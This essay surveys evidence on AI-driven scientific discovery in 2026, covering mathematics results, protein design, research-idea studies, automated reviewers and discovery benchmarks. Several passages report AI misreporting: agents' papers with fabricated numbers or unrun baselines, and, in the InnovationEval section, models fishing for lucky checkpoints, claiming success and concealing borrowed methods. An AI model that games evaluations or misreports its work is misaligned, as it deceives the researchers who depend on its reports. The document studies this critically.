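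The Erdős list is much longer, but its history is hard to use as a baseline. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems on Bloom's site changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, or five to six a month. Some of those solutions were already years old. Bloom warns that the dates show only when the site changed a problem's status.

The number of papers is rising too. Monthly submissions in combinatorics to the main preprint server nearly doubled, from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. The rise seems recent. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) analysed papers up to 2025 and found rapid growth only in AI itself. Mathematical papers contained no more theorems than before. When GPT-5.4 reviewed 4,800 proofs, it found slightly more errors in those from 2025 than in earlier ones, including algebra slips that a model could easily have caught. Most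 mathematicians were apparently not yet using models to check their work.

Optimisation means making a program faster or a method more efficient. METR followed seven series of such improvements, and none showed a clear change of pace. The chess program Stockfish has gained around 50 rating points a year since 2013, and only one change to it is credited to a language model, a speed-up of 0.6%. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, AI has contributed five improvements, which together make up a fairly small share of the progress.

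This is puzzling, because anyone can check an optimisation by running the new program and timing it. Easy checking is therefore not enough to produce a rush of discoveries. METR offers four possible explanations. People may have spent far more on searching for vulnerabilities than on optimisation, and Anthropic alone pledged up to $100 million in model use for finding and fixing them. Models may be better at some kinds of problem than others. Companies may keep their optimisation results secret, or the data may be too poor to show an acceleration.

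The data problem probably explains part of it. Researchers have improved the best proven bound on the number of operations needed to multiply large matrices only six times since 2010, so seven months without a new record would be normal even if progress had become several times faster. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program in METR's set, has one major release a year, and the data did not yet include its 2026 release. Stockfish is better evidence, because testers measure every new version against the same opponent.

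Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster. This cut overall training time by only 1%, so such gains may not show up in totals.

### The autumn results in mathematics

METR's data end before the largest wave of results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes the company's release of results from an internal model on 6 October 2026. The release included 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech and colleagues count 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, a normal rate of correction for new mathematics.

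The 199-page proof about the zeta function shows that the function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the important zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, but until October nobody had been able to rule out zeros in any strip of fixed width. The full proof of the hypothesis superseded this result six weeks later. Another paper shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no such algorithm exists for whole-number solutions, but they hadn't been able to prove the same for fractions.

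In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four. The average rose from less than one a year to the equivalent of 64 a year.

An older study, AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, suggests a similar baseline. It estimated that conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia have a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half remain unsolved a century after they are proposed. At that rate, mathematicians would settle about 0.7% of open conjectures a year. The sample leaves out conjectures that were solved quickly and forgotten, so the true half-life may be shorter, but 32 in six months would still be unusual after any plausible correction.

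These results have no direct practical use so far. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) doesn't expect anyone to use the release's new algorithm for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, because it saves so few steps. But he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 groups of papers could do new things with them, some of practical value.

### How many attempts failed

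Most announcements leave out the failures, but four large trials give both the number of problems tried and the number solved:

| System | Problems tried | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, December 2025 | 700 | 5 new solutions, some partial | 0.7% |
| A formal proof-search agent | 353 statements | 9 settled | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, up to $300 per problem | 68 | 2 settled | 3% |
| OpenAI's internal model, October 2026 | about 4,000 | 372 solved fully or in part | 9% |

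The shares don't form a trend, because the problems differ in difficulty. The statements in the second trial included variants and fragments of problems, and the nine successes clearly resolved only four whole Erdős problems. Bloom chose the 68 problems in the third trial because they looked like the hardest and most interesting ones left. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) attributes the figure of 4,000 to OpenAI. If only full solutions count, the model's success rate was about 6%.

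Aletheia's failures are the best documented. Besides its five new solutions, it gave 187 answers that mathematicians graded as wrong or as missing the intended question, and eight that matched known results. It had found five of those eight solutions in the literature, and it worked out the other three, which people later found in print.

Feng and colleagues published these figures partly because people who claim that AI accelerates science usually count only the successes. A fair account would subtract the time experts spend rejecting wrong proofs, tracking down subtle errors and searching the literature, a task that proof checkers cannot speed up.

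With a sound checker, mathematicians don't have to review failed attempts. If a model solves 3% of problems at $300 per attempt, each solution costs about $10,000 on average, and the checker rejects the other 97% of attempts. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, then matters more than single-attempt accuracy, because the checker identifies any success.

Repeated attempts help only to a limited extent. Adamczewski and Bloom let GPT-6 Astra try the 68 conjectures again, often with a larger budget. After more than $220,000 of computing, it had settled five, at about $44,000 each. It succeeded in all six attempts at one problem, all four at another, two of four at a third, and one of three at each of the last two. It completed a total of 172 attempts at 56 of the others without success. As in METR's tests of GPT-5, the average doesn't show that the model can nearly always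 solve a few problems and apparently can't solve many others at all.

### Do models take only the easiest problems?

In early 2026 Tao said that AI was very good at working through the long tail of obscure questions and "knocking off the easiest of the problems". AI had by then helped to solve about 50 Erdős problems, and some 600 remained. The "apple-picking" model of AI research generalises this observation. In this account, an agent quickly solves the problems within its reach and then gets little from further effort, while people work more slowly but keep progressing to harder problems. A better AI system can solve harder problems than the last, so its arrival brings another burst of results.

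The evidence available at the time supported Tao. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems Aletheia solved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult, and that the right expert could have solved any of them easily.

By the autumn, models had also resolved well-known problems. The 32 resolved problems on djbinder's list are among those that mathematicians discuss most, so obscurity cannot explain why they were open. Bloom, who had criticised the use of his site as a measure of AI progress, now considers the solutions to three famous Erdős problems, including the unit distance conjecture, a turning point.

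OpenAI's October figures also suggest that its model can solve more than minor problems. Leech and colleagues report that the solved problems include 90 of a "top 500" ranked by AI models. OpenAI's model therefore solved at least 18% of the top 500 problems it tried, compared with about 8% of the other 3,500. A model that could solve only minor problems would have done worse on the top 500 than on the rest. However, the ranking reflects importance more than difficulty, and OpenAI may have spent more on the famous problems, as it did on the zeta function.

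Counterexamples made up 21% of the October results, which is evidence against another version of the claim, that AI mainly finds counterexamples. These can be easier to find than a proof of a general statement, because one example is enough. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI relied on them no more than people did.

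Some of the solved problems had also resisted much effort. One of the five that GPT-6 Astra settled dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had built sets whose largest number was about 22% of 2ⁿ, and the model disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be arbitrarily small.

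Mathematicians' first reactions to the October release suggest that the methods were not all routine either. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite technique that replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, a different field. The model used it in "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that Sauer thought could not be farther apart. This is some evidence against the view that models combine only closely related ideas, although Sauer and others had already applied the technique in unexpected places. The reactions date from the first days after the release, before anyone had studied most of the papers.

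The other half of the apple-picking model has held up better. One model's repeated attempts at Bloom's 68 conjectures soon stopped producing new solutions, and only the newest of the five models tested had solved any. Difficulty also still matters a great deal. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems in First Proof's October test, where the organisers knew that each had a solution of at most 12 pages. It solved only two of Bloom's 68 within the $300 limit. Models seem to solve the problems that are easiest for them, but many of those were not easy for people, and each new model has extended the range of problems that models can solve.

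It is also hard to say which problems are easy before someone solves them. Decades of failed attempts suggest that a problem is hard, but Adamczewski and Bloom note that a famous one may need only a small, overlooked change to a known method. Anyone can call a problem easy after a model solves it, and nobody can refute the claim. Choosing the problems in advance, as Bloom did, avoids this.

By September, Tao (2026) had a different concern and warned that AI was mining the supply of good open problems in a "non-renewable fashion". People can invent unlimited questions, such as the value of some remote digit of π, but nobody would learn anything from answering most of them. Tao compared this to a country that runs short of drinking water while surrounded by ocean. Producing good problems is itself a research skill, and people supplied every problem in these trials.

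## How good are models' ideas where checking is slow or uncertain?

A computer can check 1,000 candidate proofs in Lean overnight without accepting a false one. A laboratory that can run only 20 experiments a year has to rely on somebody's judgement to choose the 20 most promising ideas out of 1,000, and its experiments can give wrong results by chance. Data on patients' survival or the effects of a law may take years to arrive, and some claims, such as that a question is worth asking, never get a definite test. Much of the evidence on models' ideas in such fields therefore consists of experts' opinions, which can change once someone carries out the research.

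### A laboratory test of protein designs

Testing proteins in a laboratory is slow but gives fairly clear results. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, describes how the company's general-purpose models design proteins by reasoning and writing code. In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and designed small proteins to bind to them. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which candidates to test. The protein company Onava tested 322 designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets.

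The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), compares this with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design program from 2023. Before such programs, designers relied on physics-based methods, which generally succeeded less than 1% of the time, according to *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association*. GPT-6.2 did much better, but it used specialised models that the older methods lacked.

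The comparison with RFdiffusion is rough because hit rates depend heavily on the target. *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), on the Japanese site oaoage, lists 18 hits for the easiest of the five targets and one for the hardest. If Onava tested about 64 designs for each target, the hit rates ranged from 28% to under 2%. A different choice of targets could therefore have put GPT-6.2 above RFdiffusion or far below it. Newer specialised programs also report results differently. *BoltzGen* found strong binders for 66% of nine unfamiliar targets after testing at most 15 designs for each, which is a share of targets rather than of designs.

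A hit rate of one in nine can be good enough when a laboratory tests the designs to find the hits. If each of 30 designs has a 10.9% chance of binding, the chance that at least one binds is 97%. For a target as hard as the hardest of the five, that chance is only about 37%.

GPT-6.2 was more successful in a second experiment, where it started from known antibody fragments that already worked and redesigned their binding loops. Of the 182 new versions, 70% bound. But binding is only the first requirement for a drug. Later tests must show that the protein is stable, does not bind to other proteins, has a useful effect in the body and is safe.

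### Ideas that looked better before anyone tried them

Most research ideas have no equivalent of a binding test, so researchers usually ask experts to rate them. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 researchers who work on language processing to write one proposal each. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. Another program rewrote all the proposals in the same style, and 79 experts rated them from 1 to 10 without knowing which were the model's. On average, they gave the model's ideas 5.64 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.84. The overall scores were too close to show which set was better.

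The experts may not have submitted their best ideas. Most thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it only in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on. The model had the advantage of writing 4,000 ideas per topic and submitting only those a ranking program put first. But only about 200 of each 4,000 were distinct.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) followed up in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* by having 43 researchers carry out ideas from the first study. Each researcher chose a topic and was randomly assigned an idea within it, from either a person or the model. They spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and writing a short paper, and 58 experts then reviewed the results blind.

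| Score out of 10 | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The model's ideas fell significantly more than the experts' ideas on all four scores. They also ended up lower on all four, but with only 43 projects, that final difference could be due to chance. Nobody had picked the ideas for their high ratings, so lucky scores returning to normal doesn't fully explain the fall. The first reviewers had overestimated the model's ideas in particular. Reviewers who saw actual experiments noticed weaknesses that were not apparent in the proposals.

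Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so these scores are poor evidence about the ideas of current models. The more important finding now is that reviewing a proposal was a poor substitute for carrying it out. Scores given before and after the work was done were only weakly correlated in most cases, and the model's ideas that reviewers found more exciting as proposals tended to get lower excitement scores afterwards. A review took about half an hour, roughly a two-hundredth of the time needed to carry out the proposal.

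### What thousands of scientists thought of models' hypotheses

Bao, Wu and colleagues ran a much larger study, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026). They reasoned that the best judges of a new hypothesis are people who have just written a paper on the same problem. They collected 121,640 preprints, which are papers posted online before journal publication. Most were in biology or medicine, and the rest in social science or chemistry.

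For each preprint, a language model extracted the puzzle, its background and the authors' own hypotheses. A filter then removed cases where the background revealed those hypotheses. Next, 26 models proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone. Each author received five of these, chosen to be as different from each other as possible, and rated each from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and how willing they were to pursue it. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

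Bao and colleagues first counted how often a hypothesis predicted that an effect is absent, such as "this gene does not influence that disease". They excluded the routine null hypotheses of statistical tests. The scientists predicted no effect in 0.8% of their papers, and every model did so significantly less often, including research agents that could search the web. In 90.6% of the cases where the scientists had predicted no effect, none of the models did.

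The models did better on diversity. Those that answer without reasoning first tended to propose similar hypotheses, but reasoning models covered a wider range, and Bao and colleagues found no significant difference in diversity between them and the human authors. This doesn't show that a reasoning model can supply distinct ideas indefinitely, because Bao and colleagues asked each model for only as many hypotheses as the authors had stated, whereas Si and colleagues asked for thousands.

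The scientists' preferences were conservative. When the same scientist rated several hypotheses, each extra point for probability went with 0.31 points more willingness to pursue the idea, compared with only 0.12 for each extra point for novelty. Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. Highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue the models' ideas, although they rated those ideas no lower for novelty, feasibility or probability. So a reasoning model may offer a wide range of ideas but have little effect on the range of research if scientists take up only the familiar ones.

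The published literature shows some sign of narrowing. Across 39 million papers in medicine and social science, the share of abstracts that report no null results (findings of no effect) had been falling, but it rose after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. This doesn't establish that language models caused the rise, since the topics researchers study and the amount of data they use were also changing.

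The scientists knew that an AI had written the hypotheses, and they did not rate hypotheses by other people for comparison, so the survey can't show whether models' ideas are better or worse than people's. The models that Bao and colleagues name, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, date from 2025, and newer ones may predict absent effects more often.

### Why it matters that models rarely predict "no effect"

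A source that predicts an effect whether or not one exists does not help anyone decide what to test. Suppose a laboratory is considering 100 possible effects, of which 20 are real. A source that predicts an effect every time is right 20 times, and the laboratory still has to run all 100 experiments. A second source predicts no effect in 60 cases and is right in 57 of them. The laboratory can skip those 60 experiments and miss only three real effects.

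The second source also makes the results more trustworthy. If each experiment detects a real effect 80% of the time, and reports an effect 5% of the time when there is none, testing all 100 gives 16 true findings and four false ones, so 20% are wrong. Testing only the 40 left after using the second source gives about 14 true findings and one false one, so about 8% are wrong.

Training data may explain part of the problem. Scientists seldom publish failed experiments, and some of what they know about approaches that fail exists only in notebooks and conversations, so models are trained on far more text about effects that exist than about effects that don't. Bao and colleagues also considered whether the later stages of training make models too agreeable, but models without those stages did not consistently predict more absent effects.

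The gap between models and people is small in absolute terms, because people predict no effect in fewer than one paper in 100. Some authors may also have had early results suggesting there was no effect, which no model could have had access to. A model that seldom proposes "no effect" unprompted might still rate a doubtful hypothesis as unlikely when asked how likely it is to be true.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested this with biological hypotheses whose answers were already in published data. One kind of hypothesis was that a particular drug makes a particular gene less active in one type of cancer cell. The models saw up to 16 results from related experiments and gave the probability that the data supported the hypothesis. The data supported exactly half of the hypotheses. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave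 probabilities that were too low overall, so they doubted true hypotheses too much. At least in this setting, models can reject a claim when asked about it directly, so the shortage of negative predictions seems to come more from what they propose.

### Models as judges of ideas and evidence

Developers of automated research systems often use one model to rank another's ideas, since experts cannot read thousands of proposals. In the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, the best model judge matched the experts' division of ideas into good and bad 53% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. The experts agreed with each other only 56% of the time.

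Bao and colleagues had three models rate the hypotheses on the scale the scientists had used. The correlation with the scientists' ratings did not exceed 0.35 for any quality. The models rated almost every hypothesis slightly above the middle of the scale, whereas the scientists gave weak ideas very low marks. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores barely changed this.

The cost of a weak judge is easy to estimate. If quality and scores both follow a bell curve, and both count in standard deviations above the average, then:

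average quality of the chosen ideas = r × average score of the chosen ideas

Here r is the correlation between score and quality. If the laboratory picks the 20 highest-scoring ideas out of 1,000, their scores will be about 2.4 standard deviations above average. Their quality would also be about 2.4 standard deviations above average if the judge were perfect, but only about 0.85 if r were 0.35, and one in five of all the ideas reaches that level. Even this estimate depends on treating the scientists' ratings as the true quality, which the results of Si and colleagues give reason to doubt.

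Model judges may also favour ideas from models. Bao and colleagues asked two models to score the hypotheses for novelty. DeepSeek-R1 gave the models' hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the authors' own 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. The scientists' ratings do not support such a gap, although the scientists did not score both sets blind. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, cites similar evidence that automated reviewers inflate the scores of papers written by models and mark down critical statements or warnings about risks.

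Training on experts' preferences helps models judge hypotheses. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small open model on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated. In 69% of new biology pairs, it picked the hypothesis the scientist had found more novel, while the best existing model built to predict human preferences stayed close to chance.

Current models are better at judging evidence than at judging ideas, but they are still unreliable. In the test by Igoe and colleagues, Opus 5 assigned a higher probability to a supported hypothesis than to an unsupported one 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so 74% of the time. But their probabilities were so poorly calibrated that neither model scored significantly better than a constant forecast of 50%. The team then trained a small open model on 96,000 past cases, and one version ranked the pairs correctly 82% of the time. When the team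 left one area of biology out of the training, the model's calibration carried over to that area but its ability to rank hypotheses did not, so a laboratory in a new field could not count on the same improvement in ranking.

A model also has to draw valid conclusions from data. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on scientific data sets, most of them artificial so that the right answer was certain. On open questions, GPT-5.4 was right 95% of the time when describing the data, but only 53% when estimating the effect of a change and 47% when explaining the process behind a result. Stronger models usually found the relevant variables, then chose the wrong analysis or drew a conclusion the data did not support.

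### Papers that look sound until reviewers open the files

Weak analysis is hard to spot in a well-written paper. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had three coding agents carry out computer science projects, from choosing an idea to writing the paper. Each agent attempted each of 13 topics three times, which produced 117 papers at about $9 each.

An automated reviewer that read only the text gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45, compared with 5.42 for human submissions to a leading machine-learning conference. The three agents then reviewed every paper with access to the code, logs and data, and the researchers checked the problems by hand.

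| Agent | Score from text | Score with files | Text and files disagree | False or wrong references | Too little evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% | 82% |

In some papers, the reported numbers did not match the agent's output files. Others described parts of a method that the code did not contain, or baselines that the agent had never run. Codex seldom made anything up, but it often tested an idea on one small data set and called the result a pilot study. The researchers judged none of the 117 papers good enough for a leading conference, and giving Codex more powerful hardware did not help.

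The text-only reviewer was a weak filter even for human work. It accepted 76% of the papers the conference had accepted, but also 52% of those the conference had rejected. At the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%, the checker formula given earlier implies that only about 41% of the papers this reviewer accepted would deserve acceptance.

The fall in scores could be due to the files becoming available or to the change of reviewer, because both happened at the same time. Other evidence suggests the files matter a great deal. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a study in which auditors looking for hidden flaws in automated research were right 53.7% of the time from the paper alone and 81.5% with the working files.

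Nobody checked the human conference papers against their code, so we can't tell from the study how much worse the agents are in this respect. People's papers contain such errors too. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), one paper claimed 1,000 random repetitions of a test, but an AI reviewer read the code and found that the program had run 68 fixed ones. So an AI reviewer that reads the code can be useful, even if one that reads only the text is not.

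Not every agent oversells its results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects in which agents started with marketable claims, then dropped them and reported negative results. The researchers read the code and found no significant cheating, although seven of the 11 people they had surveyed expected the agent to select favourable results. The projects show that an agent can report finding no effect after running an experiment, even if models seldom predict that result beforehand, but two projects are too few to show how common such honesty is.

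### Do models now have research taste?

Research taste is skill in choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. In November, Hall and Myers (2026) published a test of it, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* They asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. They gave the models summaries of 22 papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political economist and Hall's former adviser, as examples of good taste. Doctoral students and AI graders then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. For each pair, they chose which design would answer its question more convincingly and which study would teach more about something important.

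The models improved suddenly at designing studies. Early models mostly compared states that had a policy with states that did not, which makes it hard to separate the policy's effect from other differences between the states. Graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time. Almost all the leading models released since January 2026 have beaten Snyder's published designs, largely because they look for natural experiments, where chance or an arbitrary rule decides who is affected.

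The same models mostly failed to choose better questions, and graders found theirs substantially less valuable than Snyder's. But the human graders also did not consistently agree on which questions were good. Both findings can be true, because if two graders each prefer Snyder's question in 65% of pairs, but for unrelated reasons, they will agree on only about 55% of pairs, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. Hall and Myers suggest that the quality of a question in political science may not be well defined, in which case no model could clearly beat people at choosing good ones.

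Neither comparison is quite even. Snyder had to find real data and carry out each study, while the models only had to describe theirs. A proposed natural experiment may fail because the records don't exist or officials ignored the rule. Models had trouble with this step in Epoch's October test. The comparison of questions favours Snyder, because Hall and Myers chose papers that had already proved influential.

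Hall and Myers cite an October analysis by P-Zero, which measures what it calls "experimental research taste" in AI research. P-Zero estimates that models have become twice as good at directing their own research every three months since December 2025, and that they have passed the baseline set by human experts. The estimate is plausible for AI research, where many experiments finish within hours and give a clear score, so a model can quickly learn which choices work. It is weak evidence about medicine or politics, where a bad choice may go unnoticed for years.

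What counts as the "expert baseline" also matters. In the study by Si and colleagues, it was experts' own ideas, most of them thought up on the spot. Bao and colleagues instead use the rate at which independent reviewers of conference papers agree with each other, which is 61%. Their trained judge matched scientists' views on novelty in biology 69% of the time. But a program can beat that baseline by predicting conventional opinion, without having better taste than anyone. If each reviewer sides with the majority view 73% of the time, two reviewers will agree 61% of the time, and a program that always gives the majority view will match any one reviewer 73% of the time. That program would miss an idea like Galois's, which most experts of the day rejected.

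Leading models still have room to improve, even at choosing experiments. Igoe and colleagues let models pick which biological result to see next, and their small trained model gained about 2.5 times as much information per experiment as the best leading model. Overall, the evidence supports the claim that current models can design a study on paper at least as well as experts in some fields, but not yet the claim that they choose better questions. Testing this would require people to carry out the chosen studies and see which ones other researchers build on.

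## What would it take to measure reliable discovery?

To show that a model makes discoveries reliably, researchers would need to know how often it succeeds, what each success costs, and how many of its claimed results are real. Announcements rarely include all three. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao said that most of the evidence had "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". Adamczewski and Bloom summarise his reasons, which include unreported failures, costs and prompts, and uncertainty about how much of a solution was already in print. They add that nobody had systematically compared different models on the same problems.

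Researchers have tried to do better by writing questions based on real research, hiding a known discovery from the model, collecting unsolved problems, or asking about events that haven't happened yet.

### Questions drawn from research

For the Scientific Discovery Evaluation, a benchmark from December 2025, experts broke research projects in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics into smaller scenarios and wrote questions about each. They also had models work on whole projects, proposing hypotheses and interpreting results. Models made progress on some projects despite scoring poorly on the related questions, so the scores were an imperfect guide to how well models could do the research. Those models are now out of date, but the finding still matters for the design of such tests.

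Fixed questions are easy to grade, and researchers can put them to every model many times under the same conditions, without giving any model help. But somebody already knows the answers, and they can leak into training data. Experts have also done part of the research in advance by choosing the questions.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), the test of experimental taste mentioned earlier, leaves more of the work to the model. For each of eight open-ended problems in AI research, the model designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs the experiments. Each run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100 chip or 120 hours of real time. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the baseline. A model that reaches the expert's score with half the computing counts as having twice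 the expert's taste.

On this measure Claude Opus 5.5 beat the experts by a factor of 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of their cost. The three-month doubling time given earlier for leading models also uses this measure. The same models' final scores show no acceleration and double only every 14.6 months. Both figures can be right. If each doubling of computing adds only a few points, a model that is a few points better can reach the same score with half the computing. A forecast based on TasteVal therefore depends heavily on which measure it uses.

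Sherburn keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, but this also prevents outsiders from judging whether the eight problems are representative of AI research. The design doesn't test whether a model would choose a problem worth solving, since Sherburn supplied all eight.

### Discoveries hidden from the model

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether a model can match a discovery that people have made but the model hasn't read about. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a late-stage training method in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes.

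Epoch asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. They didn't have to find SDPO itself, only to match its improvement:

share of the gain = (new method's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score)

For example, if the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a method that scored 51.5 would achieve 15% of SDPO's gain. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. It had to come up with ideas, write the code, run and analyse the experiments, and decide when to stop.

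On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the share fell to 15%. Even this improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods Sol had access to. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models nevertheless reported success. They had repeated almost identical training runs, which lets a useless method look good by luck, and their transcripts show they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups described the methods in detail but didn't make clear that the methods had little effect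 or that other people had invented them. Owen and Bye leave open whether the models were cheating deliberately or confused, but in either case a person would have to check everything the models produced.

While Epoch was finishing the study, newer models came out that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Its account of the work never mentioned the method, although it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned the attempt after several experiments went badly. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these models matched the original result, so part of their difficulty was in carrying out an idea they already had.

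InnovationEval has so far used only one innovation, which limits what its main result can show. Epoch chose a paper whose method worked, and nobody knows how many other researchers tried to beat a similar baseline and failed. Suppose only one competent team in 20 would have found an improvement as large as SDPO's with the same resources. Two competent teams would then both fail about 90% of the time, just as the two models did. To compare models with people, Epoch would have to give human teams the same task and budget, and repeat the test with many innovations. The models' false claims are more informative than their failure to find a large improvement, because false claims count against them however hard the task was.

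A discovery also stays hidden only until developers train the next model, so the test needs a steady supply of new papers. Testers have to check what each model already knows. A reader of *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* gave models the title of a paper and asked for its authors' surnames. Six models, with four tries each, named none of one paper's six authors. This is useful evidence that the models didn't already know the work, but not proof, since a model can learn a method without remembering who invented it.

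Unpublished papers make safer tests. In each of the two projects described earlier from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents took on the central question of a paper submitted to a leading conference but not yet published. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the research questions. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as conference reviewers would. R&D World reports scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections, and one reviewer called the agents' experimental choices "bizarre, and hard to understand".

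The authors are among the people best qualified to grade such work, but they knew an agent had done it, and they may have been hard on approaches unlike their own. Each test also uses up an unpublished paper and takes several days of its authors' time.

Someone could instead train a model only on texts from before a famous discovery. *A method for empirical back-testing* suggests using any cut-off date in the last 400 years, and having a modern model write extra training text where too little survives. That would be risky, because the modern model was trained on texts about the discovery, and its choice of words or emphasis could reveal it.

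### Lists of unsolved problems

Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems uses unsolved problems because complete answers to them can't be in the training data. Mathematicians proposed the problems, and a board of three, including Thomas Bloom, reviewed them. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, a problem in the lowest of the four tiers must be at least ten years old, and two independent teams must have worked on it. A solution to a top-tier problem would be a candidate for one of the year's best results in all of mathematics.

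The answer to each problem is something that is hard to find but that a program can check, such as a particular kind of matrix with 668 rows and columns. When the list launched in July 2026, models got four attempts at each problem, with web search and up to a million tokens of output per attempt. Grading is easy once the checking program exists, but writing the program takes a mathematician a lot of work. Epoch sells access to the programs to help pay for that work, and in September OpenAI was still the only buyer. A lab with access can test as many candidate answers as it likes before it announces one.

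The format leaves out most of mathematics, because most open problems ask for a general proof. Some of the objects may also not exist. Epoch estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution that its programs could accept. If models solved 15 of 50 problems, that would be between 33% and 50% of the solvable ones.

Even counting AI's successes is hard, as the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* shows. Its list of unsolved problems had 50 entries at launch in July. Epoch retires each problem once someone solves it, so it doesn't give models a percentage score. In August, Epoch provisionally credited AI with the 668-row matrix, which three people and Claude had found together. It credited people with solving a problem about a symmetry group called M₂₃, because one of the solvers thought it "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI contributions.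 In September, it introduced a "human + AI" label for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI, and moved several problems to it. Epoch suggests counting these as AI solutions when an analysis needs a yes or no.

Judgements of a problem's importance can also change after AI solves it. In March, Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* announced that AI had solved a conjecture from 2019, which its author had rated "moderately interesting". In July, Epoch removed the problem from its list, judging in hindsight that it wasn't notable enough. That may have been right, but if people judge problems more critically once AI has solved them, the list will understate what AI has done. Epoch also stopped displaying models' failed attempts in June, although it had built the list partly to provide a "denominator" for AI's successes.

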